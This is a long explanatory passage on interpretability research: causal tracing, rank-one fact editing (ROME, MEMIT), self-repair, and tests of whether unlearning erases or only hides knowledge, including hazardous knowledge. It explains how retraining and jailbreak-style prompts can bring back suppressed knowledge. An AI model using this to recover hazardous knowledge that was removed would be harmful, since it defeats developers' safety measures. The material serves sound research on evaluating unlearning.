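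$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If restoring some layers raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the running total at the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLP layers had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also found strong effects near the output at the last word of the prompt, where the model is about to answer anyway.

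They concluded that the middle MLP layers recognize the subject and add what the model knows about it to the running total, and that attention later carries this to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, writing a new fact into one of them would not show which layer had held the original fact.

### ROME's edit

ROME changes the second weight matrix of one MLP layer, $W$. It treats the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name as a key $k_*$, which the matrix turns into an output $Wk_*$. The key here is a pattern across all the layer's neurons, unlike in Geva and colleagues' account, where each neuron has its own key. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME first searches for an output $v_*$ that would lead the rest of the model to answer "Paris". It then changes the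 matrix so that the key produces that output:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. Including its inverse concentrates the edit in directions that ordinary text seldom uses, which limits the damage to other facts. The edit is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

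For example, take a layer with two inputs, one output and weights $W = [2, 1]$. Let the Space Needle's key be $(1, 1)$, which gives an output of 3, and suppose the model would say "Paris" if the output were 8. If ordinary text uses the first direction four times as heavily as the second, $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(0.25, 1)$. The change is then

$$\frac{8-3}{1.25} \times [0.25,\; 1] = [1,\; 4]$$

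The new weights are $[3, 5]$, and the Space Needle's key now gives 8. The layer's response to the common input $(1, 0)$ rises only from 2 to 3, while its response to the rarer $(0, 1)$ rises from 1 to 5.

The formula doesn't require the layer to contain the old fact. If the original weights were $[0, 0]$, the same calculation would give $[1.6, 6.4]$, and the output would again be 8. ROME can therefore write "Paris" into a layer that contributed nothing to "Seattle", as long as the layer's neurons respond distinctively to the Space Needle and later layers pass the new signal on.

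ROME worked very well as an editing method. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert into models. After the edits, GPT-2 XL nearly always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. When they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text about his collaboration with "a fellow physician". It described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, just as it had before the edit.

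Meng and colleagues also tried editing at different tokens and layers. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and they carried over best to rephrased prompts around layer 18, close to where tracing effects were strongest. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts.

In a follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers. Every MLP layer adds to the same running total, so each can supply part of the change. In GPT-J, they used tracing to choose layers 3 to 8. After they made 10,000 edits at once, the model gave the desired answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when they used ROME to edit the facts one after another. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026), for example, traces six models to decide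 where to edit them.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Tracing and editing agreed only in their averages. Both averages can peak in the middle layers even if tracing reveals nothing about the best place to edit a particular fact. If tracing points to layer 3 for a fact about one landmark and layer 18 for a fact about another, and the model stores the facts there, editing should work best at layer 3 for the first and layer 18 for the second.

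Hase and Bansal tested this with 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They first traced each fact. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to edit each fact at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

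At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Edits there worked slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there more strongly. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and Bansal then measured how much of the variation in edit success they could explain from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both:

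| Information used | $R^2$, the share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once they knew which layer an edit had changed, knowing the tracing effect told them almost nothing more about whether the edit would succeed.

One reason for caution is that ROME rarely failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the 0.947 probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. The last layer is also poorly suited to this kind of edit, whatever it stores. ROME inserts a new signal at the subject's name, and attention in a later layer must carry it to the end of the prompt. No attention follows the last layer, so a failed edit there doesn't show that the knowledge is elsewhere.

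Because ROME edits succeed at nearly every layer, a successful edit cannot show which layer holds the fact. Hase and Bansal also found no useful relationship between where a fact was located and edit success when they scored edits on paraphrases or on similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset, or located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise.

### Erasing, reinforcing and forcing a fact

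Location might matter more for other kinds of edit. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge has no false answer to insert, for example. Hase and Bansal therefore tried four variants, each closer in some way to what tracing does:

| Variant | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Seattle" less probable |
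| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Seattle" more probable |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy subject | Make "Seattle" probable despite the noise |

They made each kind of edit with ROME, with MEMIT, and by fine-tuning either one layer or five. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain than in the first experiment. Adding the tracing effect raised that figure by at most 3.2 percentage points.

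The result for Fact Erasure is the most relevant to hazardous knowledge. Knowing where tracing located a fact barely helped in choosing where to suppress it. But Fact Erasure only lowers the probability of an answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether tracing could help a developer remove the information from the weights.

Fact Forcing, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model to say "Seattle" despite the noise, was a partial exception. Tracing explained about 3 extra percentage points of the variation, a small but statistically significant amount. Hase and Bansal attribute this to the noisy prompt, which tracing also uses, because changing the desired answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other variants. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

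These experiments used short statements of single facts and two models with at most 6 billion weights. Newer work mostly supports their conclusion. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the one layer that worked best across a whole dataset. On CounterFact, the single layer succeeded at least 98.7% of the time in all three models, compared with 100% for the individually chosen layers. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where Gemma scored 85.4% with the single layer and 93.0% with individually chosen layers. Choosing the layer by tracing gave only 68.2%.

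When editing a single layer works for every fact, it seems more likely that the layer is a good place to write edits than that it holds every fact. The traces in GPT-J peaked in many different layers, which is hard to reconcile with one layer holding them all.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in hidden words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to the usual early-to-middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name. Edits worked over a broad range of layers, and the best range overlapped with the traced one but did not match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits directly.

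Some evidence supports tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, edits at layers and words with larger tracing effects were also better and more specific. Its tracing effects are averages, though, so the result resembles Meng and colleagues' original comparison more than Hase and Bansal's. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested a version of Gemma 3 that processes images. Choosing layers by tracing instead of always editing the last three raised the success rate only from 94.8% to 95.2%, but it raised the score on a harder test of whether edits generalized from 70.9% to 75.0%. Tracing can be a useful rough guide to which layers to edit without showing where the model stores a given fact.

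### Why tracing and editing disagree

Tracing follows information through a model's activations as the model recalls a fact, whereas an edit changes weights. Information can have a strong effect somewhere other than where it entered. Suppose weights in layer 5 connect the Space Needle to Seattle but add only a weak signal, which layer 15 amplifies. If the noise drowns out that signal, restoring layer 5's output will do little, while restoring layer 15's output will bring back the answer. The trace will point to layer 15, although the connection is in layer 5.

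An edit can override a fact without changing the weights that hold it. Each layer adds to a running total, which does not keep the layers' contributions separate. Suppose layers 15, 16 and 17 each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 add 8 points to the score for "Paris". If the later layers respond as before, "Paris" wins by 8 to 6. The model now gives the wrong city, even though the weights that produced "Seattle" are unchanged.

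Hase and Bansal summarize their version of this idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They are unsure about it because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones. They cite evidence that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, but Meng and colleagues cite a finding that changing the order of layers makes little difference. Still, the hypothesis explains very well why ROME succeeds in so many places.

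Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KnowledgeDebugger* that fits it too. Their software shows which words score highest in a model's running total after each layer. When they gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of South Africa was the token "Cape", which entered the top ten at layer 39. "South" took first place at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already in first place by layer 24.

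Benz and colleagues argue that if the edit had updated the model's existing knowledge of Musk's birthplace, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. Their evidence is a single example in an old model, and it doesn't show what happened to the original fact. But "Germany" appeared early, which looks more like the effect of a strong new signal than a correction to existing knowledge.

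Traces also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared random noise with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower by the Colosseum, on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the tracing effect of the MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16, but with replacement the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on the number of restored layers.

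Random noise gives a model input unlike anything it saw in training, which may disrupt how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda prefer replacement for this reason, although they don't dismiss the results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak. Replacement also tests something slightly different. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so when one name replaces the other, restoring an activation has to bring back what distinguishes them, whereas after random noise it may only have to bring back the information that the subject is a landmark.

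Even with the same kind of noise, changing the wording can move the peak. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how they phrased the prompt. For the Space Needle and Seattle, they got layer 18 or 14. These are a few hand-picked cases, but two developers who traced the same hazardous fact with different prompts could easily edit different layers. Training can also move the peak. *Moir* reports that it shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 when a Qwen3 model learned to follow instructions.

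### The best edit at a random site

Hase and Bansal compared layers, while Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a much smaller location would do better. They studied the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B. Earlier researchers had made this model more truthful by applying a method called inference-time intervention to 16 heads. Those researchers chose the heads whose probes could best tell true answers from false ones.

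Wang and Veitch first repeated this experiment with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. For each head, the method finds the average difference between its activations on true and false answers, then pushes its activations in the direction of the true ones as the model writes. They scored the answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, so that the model could not score well with empty answers.

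The 16 chosen heads did much better than 16 sets of randomly chosen heads, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). A researcher who stopped there would have had a specific location, a successful intervention and a random control, which is more than many studies report.

But the comparison favored the chosen heads, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to set the direction in which to push them. If a probe can barely separate true from false answers at some head, the average difference there will be mostly noise, and pushing in that direction will do little. Pushing the random heads in the right direction might have made the model truthful.

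To find out, Wang and Veitch trained the best intervention they could for each set of heads. They showed the model pairs of true and false answers and adjusted a small change to its weights until the model favored the true ones. The change could act only through the selected heads. For comparison, they trained a version that could act through every head.

With these better interventions, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as the whole model. The same random sets as before often did just as well. They had failed earlier because the intervention was poor rather than because of their location.

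Intervening on sixteen heads might be flexible enough to produce almost any behavior, so Wang and Veitch repeated the test with single heads. They picked 24 at random and trained the best intervention for each. Five worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had a high probing score. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work. A researcher who had tested only one of these heads could have concluded that truthfulness was located in it.

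"Fine-tuning the whole model" here meant only a small change to the output weights of each attention layer, so the single heads were not matching the best that any training could achieve. The heads chosen by probing also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads could have more to do with what the model knows than with what it says, but they don't consider this good evidence of location either.

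This experiment concerned truthfulness, not a stored fact. Alpaca had presumably already learned many of the true answers, so the intervention only needed to change which answers it gave. It isn't very surprising that many heads can do that, but a single head could hardly supply a virology protocol that the model had never learned. The result therefore applies most directly to claims about behavior, such as the claim that certain heads make a model refuse dangerous requests. Hase and Bansal provide better evidence about facts, and they reach a similar conclusion with a different method.

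The experiment also shows how to make a random control fair. Researchers who spend weeks tuning an edit for one region should put the same effort into editing the matched random regions. Otherwise, the edit to the chosen region may work better only because it was tuned more.

### Using a pathway that is normally unused

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda explained how an intervention can succeed at a place the model doesn't normally use. They studied interventions on a single direction in a model's activations. In this kind of intervention, researchers run the model on two prompts, take the part of one run's activation that lies along the chosen direction, and copy it into the other run. If the answer changes accordingly, the direction seems to carry the information that distinguishes the prompts.

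They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that returns whatever number it receives. For an input $x$, its three hidden units have activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit contains the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to it but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Suppose the input is 1 in one run and 5 in another, so the activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. A researcher copies the part that lies along the diagonal between the first two units, the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, from the second run into the first. The activations become $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is

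$$2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

The network now behaves as if its input were 5. The first two units appear to carry the number, although the network never used them to produce its output. The first unit differed between the two runs, and the intervention moved part of that difference into the second unit, which was normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had indicated that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. But they trained a direction in that MLP's activations to change the answer, and copying activations along that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%.

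Two checks exposed the problem. First, part of the direction had no connection to the MLP's output, like the first unit in the tiny network. Removing this part should not have mattered if the rest carried the information, but the effect fell to 13.5%. Second, copying the MLP's entire activation raised the preference for the correct name by 8%. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights have learned nothing, so a successful intervention on them cannot show that they store something.

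A direction in the running total after layer 8 did pass these checks. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. Removing the part of the direction that the relevant later heads do not read still left a reduction of 127.5%, as expected if the model really uses the direction.

The same mechanism can explain ROME's success. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that they could closely approximate ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction. These interventions too depended on a part of the direction with no connection to the layer's output, and removing that part eliminated almost all of their effect. ROME can therefore create a new route from the subject to the answer in a layer that had no part in recalling the fact. This is acceptable when the purpose is to change the model, but it is a mistake to assume that the route existed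 before the edit.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The first objection has some merit. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if the hidden units of the tiny network are described along different axes, the misleading direction becomes the one the network uses, so whether a direction is "really" used depends partly on which units of the model one treats as basic.

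This dispute over what counts as an illusion is about how to interpret interventions on activations, and it matters less for weight edits. Whichever side is right, ROME's formula works on a layer that never held the fact, and Hase and Bansal found that edits succeed at nearly every layer they tried.

### What a successful edit establishes

If a developer edits a region and the model gives the intended new answer, the developer has shown that the region can influence that answer. If the model also gives the new answer when the question is paraphrased, and keeps its other knowledge, the edit is good enough for correcting an outdated fact.

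Successfully editing a fact in a region does not show that the region held the old fact. The implanted memories in mice have the same limitation, since making a mouse fear box A by stimulating its hippocampus does not show that an ordinary fear of box A would be stored there. A successful edit also does not rule out that other regions hold the fact, or that the old version remains. If the edit only outweighs the old answer, a developer who replaces a correct step in a pathogen protocol with a false one may publish a model that still contains the correct step.

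These experiments also do not show that knowledge has no location. A fact could be stored entirely in layer 15 and still be easy to override by editing layer 6. Hase and Bansal say that tracing and editing address different questions, and that their results do not make tracing's conclusions false. When edits work equally well at the claimed region and at random ones, the test does not distinguish between them.

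Editing could still provide some evidence if edits to the claimed region worked better than edits elsewhere. The developer would need to train the best edit for the claimed region and for many matched random regions, allowing each the same size of change. The developer should compare the results separately for each fact, because one layer may be the best place to edit everything. Even a clearly better result could mean only that the region is well placed to influence the answer, for example because many later layers use its output. To find out whether the region holds the knowledge, the developer would have to remove its contents and check what the rest of the model can still produce.

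## Telling deleted knowledge from hidden knowledge

Suppose a developer disables the region that supposedly holds a model's knowledge of smallpox, and the model stops answering questions about smallpox correctly. The knowledge may be gone, but there are three other explanations:

- The knowledge is unreachable, like the memory in a silent engram, because the region held only a retrieval step.
- The knowledge is drowned out by a stronger signal for something else, as can happen to an old fact after an edit.
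- The model is damaged in general, and would also fail questions about measles or arithmetic.

General damage is the easiest explanation to check, because the developer can ask the model about harmless topics such as measles and arithmetic. The other explanations are hard to tell apart with an output-level score, which is based only on the model's answers or their probabilities. Unlearning methods add to the difficulty. RMU, for example, trains the model to redirect its activations on forget-set text, which it can learn to do without losing any knowledge from its weights.

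### Answers that survive an ablation

A correct answer after an ablation is also ambiguous, because the ablated region may have had nothing to do with the answer, or other parts of the model may have compensated for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation, known as self-repair, in a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers.

McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds directly to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that score falls when researchers disable the layer and let the rest of the model respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be at least as large because disabling a layer can also disrupt the layers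 that depend on it. On one prompt, when the researchers disabled the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 compensated by adding much more to the answer's score than before. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing on ordinary text when they disabled single attention heads in several families of models. They define self-repair as the expected drop in the correct next word's score minus the actual drop. If a head adds 0.5 to the score, and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the correct word scored higher without the head than with it.

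Self-repair does not require the model to keep a backup copy of the fact. Attention moves information that is already in the model, so layers 18 and 20 could both fetch a fact that the model stores only once. McGrath and colleagues also found that some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and lower it less when that answer is already weaker. This restores part of the score without supplying any information about the fact.

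Arithmetic accounts for some of the rest. Before a model makes its prediction, it divides the final running total by a number proportional to the total's size. Suppose the total is $(6, 8)$, which has a size of 10, and the score for "Paris" is the second number divided by the size, or 0.8. Disabling a head that contributed $(0, 3.5)$ leaves $(6, 4.5)$. If the model still divided by 10, the score would be 0.45. But the size has fallen to 7.5, so the score is 0.6, and the division restores 0.15 of the 0.35 that would have been lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could account for around 30% of self-repair.

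The effect also depends on how researchers disable a component. Replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text keeps the running total close to its usual size, while replacing it with zeros can shrink the total considerably. In one small model, zeroing a head that supported the correct word sometimes raised that word's score, even though the division was the only step after the head. Deleting a region's weights also zeroes its output, so a developer who tests a region this way can easily underestimate how much the model normally uses it.

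Mice without PKMzeta took weeks to compensate with a related enzyme, but a model compensates for an ablated region within a single prediction. A weak ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that the region is unimportant. Why an answer survives ablation matters less to a developer who wants to publish the model, since the model can still give that answer.

### Savings in relearning

Psychologists have long had a way to detect memories that people cannot recall. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and learned them again. If a list took 20 readings the first time and 12 the second, he had saved 8 readings, or 40%, so some of the first learning must have remained.

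A recovery test applies this idea to models. Researchers train the altered model further and measure how much of the removed knowledge returns, or how quickly. They need to compare it with a model that never had the knowledge, because further training improves that model too. It learns the format of the questions, for instance, and which kinds of answer tend to be right. A simple score would be

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{never}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never}}}$$

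where each $A$ is a model's accuracy after the same further training. Suppose the original model scores 80%, the never-trained model 30% and the altered model 70%. Then $R$ is 0.8, and most of the knowledge was still there. If the altered model scores 32%, $R$ is 0.04. Without the never-trained model, 32% might look like a partial recovery.

In Lisman's erasure test, relearning was evidence for erasure because it showed that the animal's brain still worked. But in a recovery test, relearning that is faster than first-time learning is evidence against erasure.

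If the altered model is compared directly with the never-trained one, without further training, a difference between them need not be a remnant of the knowledge. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that unlearning itself leaves lasting traces in a model's behavior and internal representations. A model made to unlearn smallpox could differ from one that never read about it only because of these traces.

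### Training on some facts and testing on others

The recovery test has two weaknesses when the knowledge is real. Researchers usually lack a baseline model that was never trained on that knowledge. Also, if the further training includes the facts they later ask about, the model may be relearning those facts.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the second problem and reduce the first. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and test it on the others. They choose facts that reveal nothing about each other. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, does not help to work out that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. If retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must have still been in the weights. This can happen because unlearning often gives a model a general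 tendency not to answer, which retraining on any of the facts can undo.

Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the model's final weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the fact been different. For example, if unlearning has removed the year the World Health Organization was founded, the weights would be the same whether the correct year was 1948 or 1949. In information-theoretic terms, the mutual information between the final weights and the correct year must be zero. This is stricter than requiring that the model not answer, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it may be stricter than safety requires.

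They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama 3 8B. Three of their four datasets covered knowledge from the model's original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general academic questions, and questions on hazardous subjects. On these three, they report a recovery rate of at least 88% for every method when it left the model's other knowledge mostly intact. On the dataset of years, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when they applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on other knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

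The 88% is the altered model's accuracy divided by the original model's accuracy, both after retraining. It isn't corrected for guessing, which gives 25% accuracy on questions with four options. If the original model scored 80%, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 31%. But correcting for guessing changes a high rate only slightly. A rate of 88% here means an accuracy of about 70%, and subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the rate to about 83%. The result is strong evidence that these methods mostly hid the knowledge.

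The fourth dataset consisted of invented people with random birth years, which the researchers first taught the model through fine-tuning. They could run the missing baseline on this dataset by taking a model that had never seen any of the birth years, retraining it on some of them, and testing it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2%, close to guessing. After unlearning with two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so those methods may have removed most of the birth years from the model. With the third method, RMU, the recovery rate was still high.

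This is some evidence that success on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge from a model's main training. However, Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset of invented facts, and its results were sensitive to a small change in the data. In an early version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the knowledge no matter which unlearning method they had used. The result changed when they removed the duplicates.

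They also checked whether their test could detect knowledge that was certainly present. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. The first half, which held the birthdays, did not change. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on some of those birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

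For a localization claim, the same design would directly test whether knowledge exists outside the region. A developer could delete the region, retrain the model on some facts, and ask it about other, independent facts. Since the retraining doesn't teach those answers, any that return must come from the weights the developer left in place. If none return, the knowledge may still be there. Deeb and Roger point out that a model could hide each fact in a different part of its weights, so that uncovering some would not help uncover the others. The design also needs independent facts, which makes it unsuitable for skills such as programming. A laboratory procedure would pose the same problem, since knowing nine steps may be enough to guess the tenth.

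### Looking for what remains in the weights

Recovery tests show that a model still has the knowledge, but not which weights carry it. Researchers can instead find some of those weights before unlearning, then check whether unlearning changes them. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, called ConceptVectors, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*.

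They used the values in MLP layers, which are the lists of numbers that neurons add to the running total. Multiplying a value by the matrix that turns the running total into word scores shows which tokens the value promotes. One value in Llama 2 promotes tokens such as "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "Vol". Each of the two models they studied has 352,256 values. They used GPT-4 to score most of these for how clearly their top tokens expressed a single concept, then reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. They then added noise to each remaining value and kept it only if this changed the model's answers about the concept much more than its answers about other concepts. This left 285 "concept vectors", 105 in Llama 2 7B and 180 in OLMo 7B.

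The table shows what several methods did to Llama 2. The first column of numbers is the overlap between the vector's top 200 tokens before and after each method. The other two compare the wording of the model's new answers with that of its original ones. In every column, 1 means no change.

| Method | Vector's top tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
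| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, adapted for unlearning | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damaging the concept vector directly | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set while still doing well on the retain set. Both it and RMU changed the answers drastically but barely changed the vectors. They also changed the answers about other concepts nearly as much, so some of their apparent success is general damage. MEMIT, which edits MLP layers directly, changed the vectors more and did less harm to answers about other concepts.

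Unlearning reduced how strongly the model used the vectors. In the original model, a concept's vector had an average activation of 2.50 when the model answered questions about that concept. One unlearning method lowered this to 2.14 and another to 1.42. Prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards mostly raised it again, in one case from 1.42 to 2.92. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses knowledge instead of erasing it, but the prompts raised activation by similar amounts in the original model, so they may not reverse anything specific to unlearning.

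An earlier study of toxic language, published by Lee and colleagues in 2024, fits the same pattern. According to Atil and colleagues, the study found that training a model to prefer inoffensive answers left the values that promote toxic language largely in place. The training made small changes elsewhere that steered the model's activations around them.

Damaging a single vector, less than 0.001% of the model's weights, changed answers about the concept far more than answers about other concepts. This is weaker evidence of location than it appears, because Hong and colleagues had kept only vectors that passed a very similar test. The selection didn't create the whole effect, since about three-quarters or more of the candidates passed. Even so, the result provides little evidence about concepts for which the search found no vector.

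Hong and colleagues caution that each vector holds only part of the model's knowledge of a concept. A vector that promotes "wand" and "Hogwarts" may store a pattern of word use more than any particular fact, as Niu and colleagues argued about knowledge neurons. An unchanged vector therefore shows that an unlearning method left something behind, but not that the model can still generate the names of Harry Potter's best friends. Even if the method had changed the vector, the knowledge might not be gone, because other weights could hold the rest.

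### Traces in the token embeddings

Searches of the MLP layers miss the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers before the first layer processes it. The embedding of "Hogwarts" may already carry a good deal of information about Harry Potter. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that knowledge returns after unlearning partly because most methods don't change this table.

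Their method, EMBER, breaks token embeddings down into features that small groups of tokens share. The embedding of "Harry", for example, might be the sum of a feature it shares with other first names and one it shares with "Hogwarts" and "wand". EMBER subtracts only the features that belong to the unwanted concept:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $F$ is the set of features linked to the concept, $z_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $y_{i,t}$ is the strength of that feature in the token's embedding, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the edit. In Llama 3.1 8B, EMBER changed at most 174 tokens per concept, or 0.14% of the vocabulary.

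Suslik and colleagues tried to erase 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, World War II and cannabis. Using EMBER to edit only the embeddings lowered Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the target concept from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise to the same tokens, scaled to the size of EMBER's edit to each one, lowered accuracy only to 76.9%. This control is much better than those in most localization studies because it shows that the direction of the change matters, not just which tokens are changed.

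The more important test was further training on text about the concept. Llama's accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers had used RMU alone, but only to 47% when they had used RMU and EMBER together. With CRISP, a method that suppresses features found by a sparse autoencoder, accuracy rose to 76% alone and 52% with EMBER. The best combination paired EMBER with a similar method for MLP layers and ended at 35%, about 6 points higher than before the further training and 10 points above guessing. No version of Llama was trained without text about Harry Potter, so it is hard to say how much of those 10 points is surviving knowledge and how much is new learning or better guessing.

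These results show that changes limited to the MLP layers leave something useful behind, but they don't establish that the embeddings store the facts. The model may have stopped recognizing the words. When Suslik and colleagues asked an edited Gemma model who the main character in Harry Potter is, it replied with a request for context, although it could still generate text about Prince Harry. A person who had forgotten the name might respond in the same way and still remember the plot. Suslik and colleagues also expect that erasing a concept from English tokens would not suppress it in other languages. If they are right, at least some of the knowledge is in later layers, and the English embeddings are one way of reaching it.

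### Where facts enter and where answers leave

If unlearning often fails because it targets retrieval, changing the weights that supply the facts should work better. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B by comparing two ways of choosing which parts of a model to train.

Output tracing methods, such as causal tracing, select the parts of a model with the largest effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favor late components that turn a fact already present in the activations into an answer. They instead looked for the MLP layers that add the fact to the activations, a process they call fact lookup. For a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained probes on every layer and chose the early layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, such as layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B. For CounterFact,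 they identified the components that write the answer, then the MLP layers that feed those components.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to unlearn which athletes play basketball but retain knowledge about football and baseball players. The table shows how often the models still gave the correct sport, first in the format used for unlearning and then in multiple choice.

| Weights trained | Original format | Multiple choice |
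|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

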